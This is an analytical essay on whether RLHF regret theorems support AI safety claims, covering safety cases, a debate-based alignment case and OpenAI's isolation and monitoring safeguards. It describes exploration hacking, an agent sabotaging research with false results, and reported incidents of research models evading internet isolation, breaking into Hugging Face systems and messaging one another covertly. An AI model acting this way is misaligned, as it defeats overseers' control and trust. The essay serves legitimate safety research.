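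## Guarantees as evidence of safety

Suppose a developer argues that a language model is safe to release because the algorithm that trained it has provably small regret. To get from the theorem to the released model, the argument needs five premises:

1. The theorem's assumptions are true of this model and its data.
2. The training run followed the algorithm that the theorem describes.
3. The objective in the theorem tracks the true reward on the responses that the trained model gives.
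4. The benchmark policy is itself safe.
5. The theorem adds up losses in a way that rules out disasters.

### Evidence for each premise

Data can refute many of a theorem's assumptions but confirm few of them. If the best-fitting reward makes systematic errors on new comparisons, realizability is false. A good fit shows only that realizability is nearly true for the responses in those comparisons. Sample-size requirements are easier to check. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* proves that training recovers the true reward's parameters exactly if there are enough prompts and they cover every direction in the feature space. With 1,000 features, rewards of size at most 1 and 99 percent confidence, the formula requires more than 2.7 trillion prompts, even if the features vary as evenly as possible. The paper describes full coverage as unrealistic and also proves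 bounds under a weaker condition. No test set could confirm that condition, because it must hold for every possible prompt and a single unusual one could violate it.

The same paper shows how a training run can differ from the analyzed algorithm. Its theorem for stochastic gradient ascent, which updates the model on one randomly chosen prompt at a time, applies to the version of the model with the smallest gradient, but developers often release the last version. The optimization error shrinks as fast as the sampling error only if the number of updates grows as the fourth power of the number of prompts. For 10,000 prompts and a constant of 1, that is 10¹⁶ updates. However, the proof bounds the optimization error in terms of the size of the gradient, so a developer could measure the gradient of the released version. This would be better evidence than the number of updates, but the theorem covers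 only policies that reweight responses according to fixed features, and a neural network's features usually change as it trains.

Experts who do not share the annotators' mistakes can check whether the objective tracks the true reward by examining a random sample of the trained model's responses. If they find no serious errors in 3,000 responses, the rate of serious errors is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million responses with no serious errors.

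Developers can sometimes inspect the benchmark before any training. If a reward model gives scores r between 0 and 1, they can draw responses from the reference policy and keep each one with probability e^(η·(r − 1)). The kept responses are exact samples from the regularized optimum. In the example with responses A, B and C, at η = 20, this keeps about one draw in 86, and about 86 percent of the kept responses are the worthless C. A developer who read a few dozen of them would see that the benchmark is bad. The method becomes impractical when the penalty is very weak, and there is no similar method for the best policy in a restricted class.

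To rule out disasters, a safety case needs either a bound on total regret well below 1, which few theorems provide, or evidence that no single mistake can be disastrous. That evidence is about the deployment, including what the model can access, how quickly people can stop it, and whether they can undo what it does.

Doubts about the premises add up. If a developer is 95 percent sure of each of the five premises and the theorem's guarantee fails with probability at most 1 percent, the argument supports at least 74 percent confidence in its conclusion. Cutting that failure probability to 0.01 percent would raise this to just under 75 percent. A more careful audit of any one premise would probably raise it more.

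### The harmful-reward test

One way to check how much a theorem contributes to a safety claim is to replace its reward with a harmful one, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and recheck the proof. If every step still holds, the theorem alone implies nothing about harmlessness, and the evidence for safety has to come from the premise that links the reward to what people want.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and that the weights are not too large. Reversing the sign of every weight produces a harmful reward but leaves the size of the weights unchanged, and the conditions on the features do not depend on the sign. The proof therefore still holds, and it shows that training approaches the best policy for the harmful reward. The paper's impact statement also says that if the training data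 contain societal biases, the stability that lets the policy generalize carries those biases into the deployed model.

The logarithmic bound of Zhao and colleagues also holds when the reward is reversed, provided the learner's candidates include the reversed reward. In the three-response example at η = 5, the optimal policy for the reversed reward gives A 87.4 percent of the time, C 11.8 percent and B, the best response, 0.7 percent. A learner that found this policy would have zero regret, even though the policy's average true reward is 0.44, below the reference policy's 0.54.

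Other theorems no longer apply when the true reward is reversed, because they explicitly assume a link to it. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues requires the learned reward to correlate positively with the true reward, and reversing the true reward makes that correlation negative. Zhu and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the true reward, which is false if the reward is reversed and the choices stay the same. This test is informative only if the people, the data and the system stay the same while a different function replaces the true reward. If people's choices changed to match the harmful reward, the theorem of Zhu and colleagues would still apply.

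A result that holds for every reward can still limit harm. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regularized optimum never makes a response more than e^η times as likely as under the reference policy. At η = 5 this factor is about 148, so a dangerous response that the reference policy gives once in a million would appear at most about once in 6,700, even if the reward favored it. This protection comes from the penalty and the reference policy, so evidence for it must come from measuring how often the reference policy gives dangerous responses.

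### Whether a conditional theorem helps

A defender of these theorems could reply that no theorem proves its own assumptions, and that a conditional result is useful because it shows which premises to check. This is true of some results. The bound for correlated proxies, for example, reduces a general worry about reward hacking to a question about one number, the correlation. A theorem can also help a developer detect a false premise. If the premises imply an average loss of at most 0.01 and an audit finds a loss of 0.1, at least one premise is almost certainly false.

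The defense is weaker when nobody can check the premise. For example, the algorithm of Hong and colleagues needs the error level in advance. To supply it, a developer would have to know the true reward of every possible response, including responses nobody has seen.

A theorem also lists only the premises that its proof uses. A proof about the penalized objective J takes the reward as given, so it does not assume that the reward reflects what people want. A developer could therefore check every listed assumption without considering this one, which matters most for safety. Some of the checking may also be wasted, because the listed assumptions are usually sufficient but not necessary. Kang's simulations, for example, violated the minimum-margin assumption and still gave good results.

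A conditional theorem is most useful for planning tests. Until someone runs those tests, it adds little evidence that a particular system is safe.

### Safety cases

Other industries have a standard format for combining such evidence. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and notes that six UK industries use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

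In a safety case for a medical chatbot, the safety objective might be fewer than one dangerous answer per million. A regret theorem could support the step from "the training data were adequate" to "the model does well on the training objective." Expert checks would have to support the step from doing well on the training objective to giving safe answers. The safety case's scope would exclude, for example, questions in languages missing from the training data.

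*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes existing safety cases for AI alignment because they mostly justify a finished system at deployment. Engineers normally use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism seems particularly relevant to learning theorems. They start from an algorithm and an objective instead of a list of possible harms, so a theorem might be excellent evidence about a hazard that was not the main concern.

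### A safety case based on a training guarantee

Most early sketches of AI safety cases relied on tests of what a system can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) instead uses theory about training as its central evidence. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

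The company trains the agent through debate. In the proposed version, a "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims and an "estimator" assigns each claim a probability. A model that simulates human judgment decides the outcome, which determines the players' rewards in training. The game is meant to make honesty the best strategy for both players. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own policy.

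The safety case has four main claims. In the table, ε′ is the error rate at the end of training and ε is a slightly higher rate allowed during deployment.

| Claim | Proposed evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the game | A proof that efficient players exist; diminishing returns from training; an exploration guarantee | Nobody knows how to obtain a robust exploration guarantee |
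| At such an equilibrium, at most a fraction ε′ of answers are wrong | A proof about the game; trials of human judgment | Systematic human errors; an unproven assumption that small errors do not change the result |
| The error rate stays below ε during deployment | Continued training on the agent's work | Does not work where a few errors could cause great harm |
| The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at error rate ε | Restricted access and regular resets | Depends on how secure the restrictions are |

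An exploration guarantee is evidence that the model is not avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward. A model might avoid them so that training does not reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Its reward would level off, and training would appear to have converged. Regret theorems usually rule this out by assuming that the algorithm determines what the learner tries. A model that could influence its own exploration would no longer match the analyzed algorithm.

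Buhl and colleagues suggest several partial checks. One is to hold the prover fixed and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward does not fall much, that is evidence the prover was not exploration hacking. But they acknowledge that robust guarantees do not yet exist and expect them to require new methods that examine a model's internal workings.

Since nobody can check all the agent's answers directly, the developers would argue for its honesty by comparing the game with an exhaustive debate, which would follow every argument and counterargument and consult a simulated human judge on every branch. This debate would take far too much computation to run. The developers would have to prove that the game gives nearly the same answers and then argue that the exhaustive debate would usually be right. The second step depends on human judgment. Random mistakes should average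 out during training, but a bias that most people share would remain. Trials could compare people's judgments with known answers in mathematics, although accuracy there may not carry over to questions that nobody can verify.

The harmful-reward test shows which claims depend on what the judge rewards. If the judge rewarded false answers, training could still reach an equilibrium, and continued training could still keep the agent there. Only the claim that the game rewards correct answers would fail. Buhl and colleagues note that exploration guarantees are much more useful if developers trust the reward, since more exploration of a bad reward may not improve the outcome.

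The final claim uses an error rate to draw a conclusion about harm. It relies on Christiano's low-stakes condition, under which a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent makes its errors where they do the most harm. If it takes 50,000 actions between resets and ε is 0.1 percent, the developers must plan for 50 coordinated bad actions. The argument works only if it would take more than 50 such actions to cause an unacceptable outcome.

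To keep the stakes low, the company runs the agent in a data center with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. The agent then sends back a research paper, and the company resets the data center. A checking version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a false result 10 percent of the time, three debates would all miss it once in a thousand cases. But the same model takes part in every debate, so its mistakes may be far from independent. In the worst case, the chance of all three missing it would stay at 10 percent.

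Buhl and colleagues do not think the sketch can currently support a strong argument that a system is aligned. They suggest combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behavior, so that the case does not depend on a single argument that could be flawed.

### What OpenAI relies on

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would start the safety case well before deployment, which partly answers the criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

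OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four kinds of safeguards: alignment, isolation, systems that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI says that developers cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

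Two incidents in the news report show why isolation needs its own evidence. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got around controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the same incident, agents that were supposed to be separate left one another messages through an internal software service. In September, an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Buhl and colleagues' argument assumes an isolated data center and a limit on coordinated actions, and both kinds of protection failed in the July incident.

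The September incident also shows how long a response can take. Monitoring detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. An agent taking one action per second would take 9,000 actions in that time. OpenAI has since built a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but it does not shorten the time people take to decide to give that order. In Christiano's bound, the possible loss grows with the number of decisions made before a correction takes effect. Tests of the response process are therefore evidence for a premise of the theorem, even though they do not involve learning.

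### What "provable" and "certifiable" mean

In the title of a learning theory paper, "provable" usually means that the conclusion follows if the assumptions hold. Readers may think it means that the conclusion is true regardless of the assumptions, especially when the conclusion contains a word such as "safe" or "aligned."

The wording of Certifiable Safe RLHF goes further than its theorem. Pandit and colleagues criticize an earlier method for meeting its constraint only on average, and they argue that guarantees for each individual case are essential against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Yet their training theorem limits only the average learned cost. They also call harmlessness "non-negotiable" because violations always incur a penalty, but a large enough gain in reward can outweigh a finite penalty. With the penalty weight of 30 used in one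 test, exceeding the limit by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.3, so a policy that gained 0.4 units of reward by doing so would score higher overall.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (January 2026) is unusual in warning readers about its own bounds. It cautions that using them in safety-critical domains without accounting for misspecification could lead to "an underestimation of alignment errors," because people's preferences may not be a weighted sum of features. The warning is useful, but it appears in the impact statement, after the conclusion. The same statement describes the bounds as validating that "alignment can be achieved with high sample efficiency," but in the theorems "alignment" means a small gap on J when the true rewards are available. The conclusion also says that RLHF can learn policies that generalize "solely from limited feedback," although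 the setup gives the learner true rewards in place of human comparisons.

Hong and colleagues state the main limits of their result in the opening summary. The primary guarantees require a known level of misspecification, so they do not cover an unknown error in the reward. The theorem for sequences of decisions assumes certain confidence and uncertainty conditions instead of proving them.

In ordinary software, a proof that a sorting function always returns a list in ascending order concerns only the code and needs no assumption about training data or human preferences. But a function that always returned an empty list would also satisfy this specification. The programmer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Nobody knows how to write the corresponding requirement for a helpful and harmless answer, so a developer has to use a learned reward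 and find separate evidence that it is accurate.

Few readers would mistake a regret bound for a claim that the model is safe if the bound were stated with its objective, benchmark and assumptions. A typical one would read: "If the reward model is in the learner's class and prompts come from the training distribution, then with 99 percent probability the average policy in this run scores within 0.01 of the best possible policy on learned reward minus the KL penalty."
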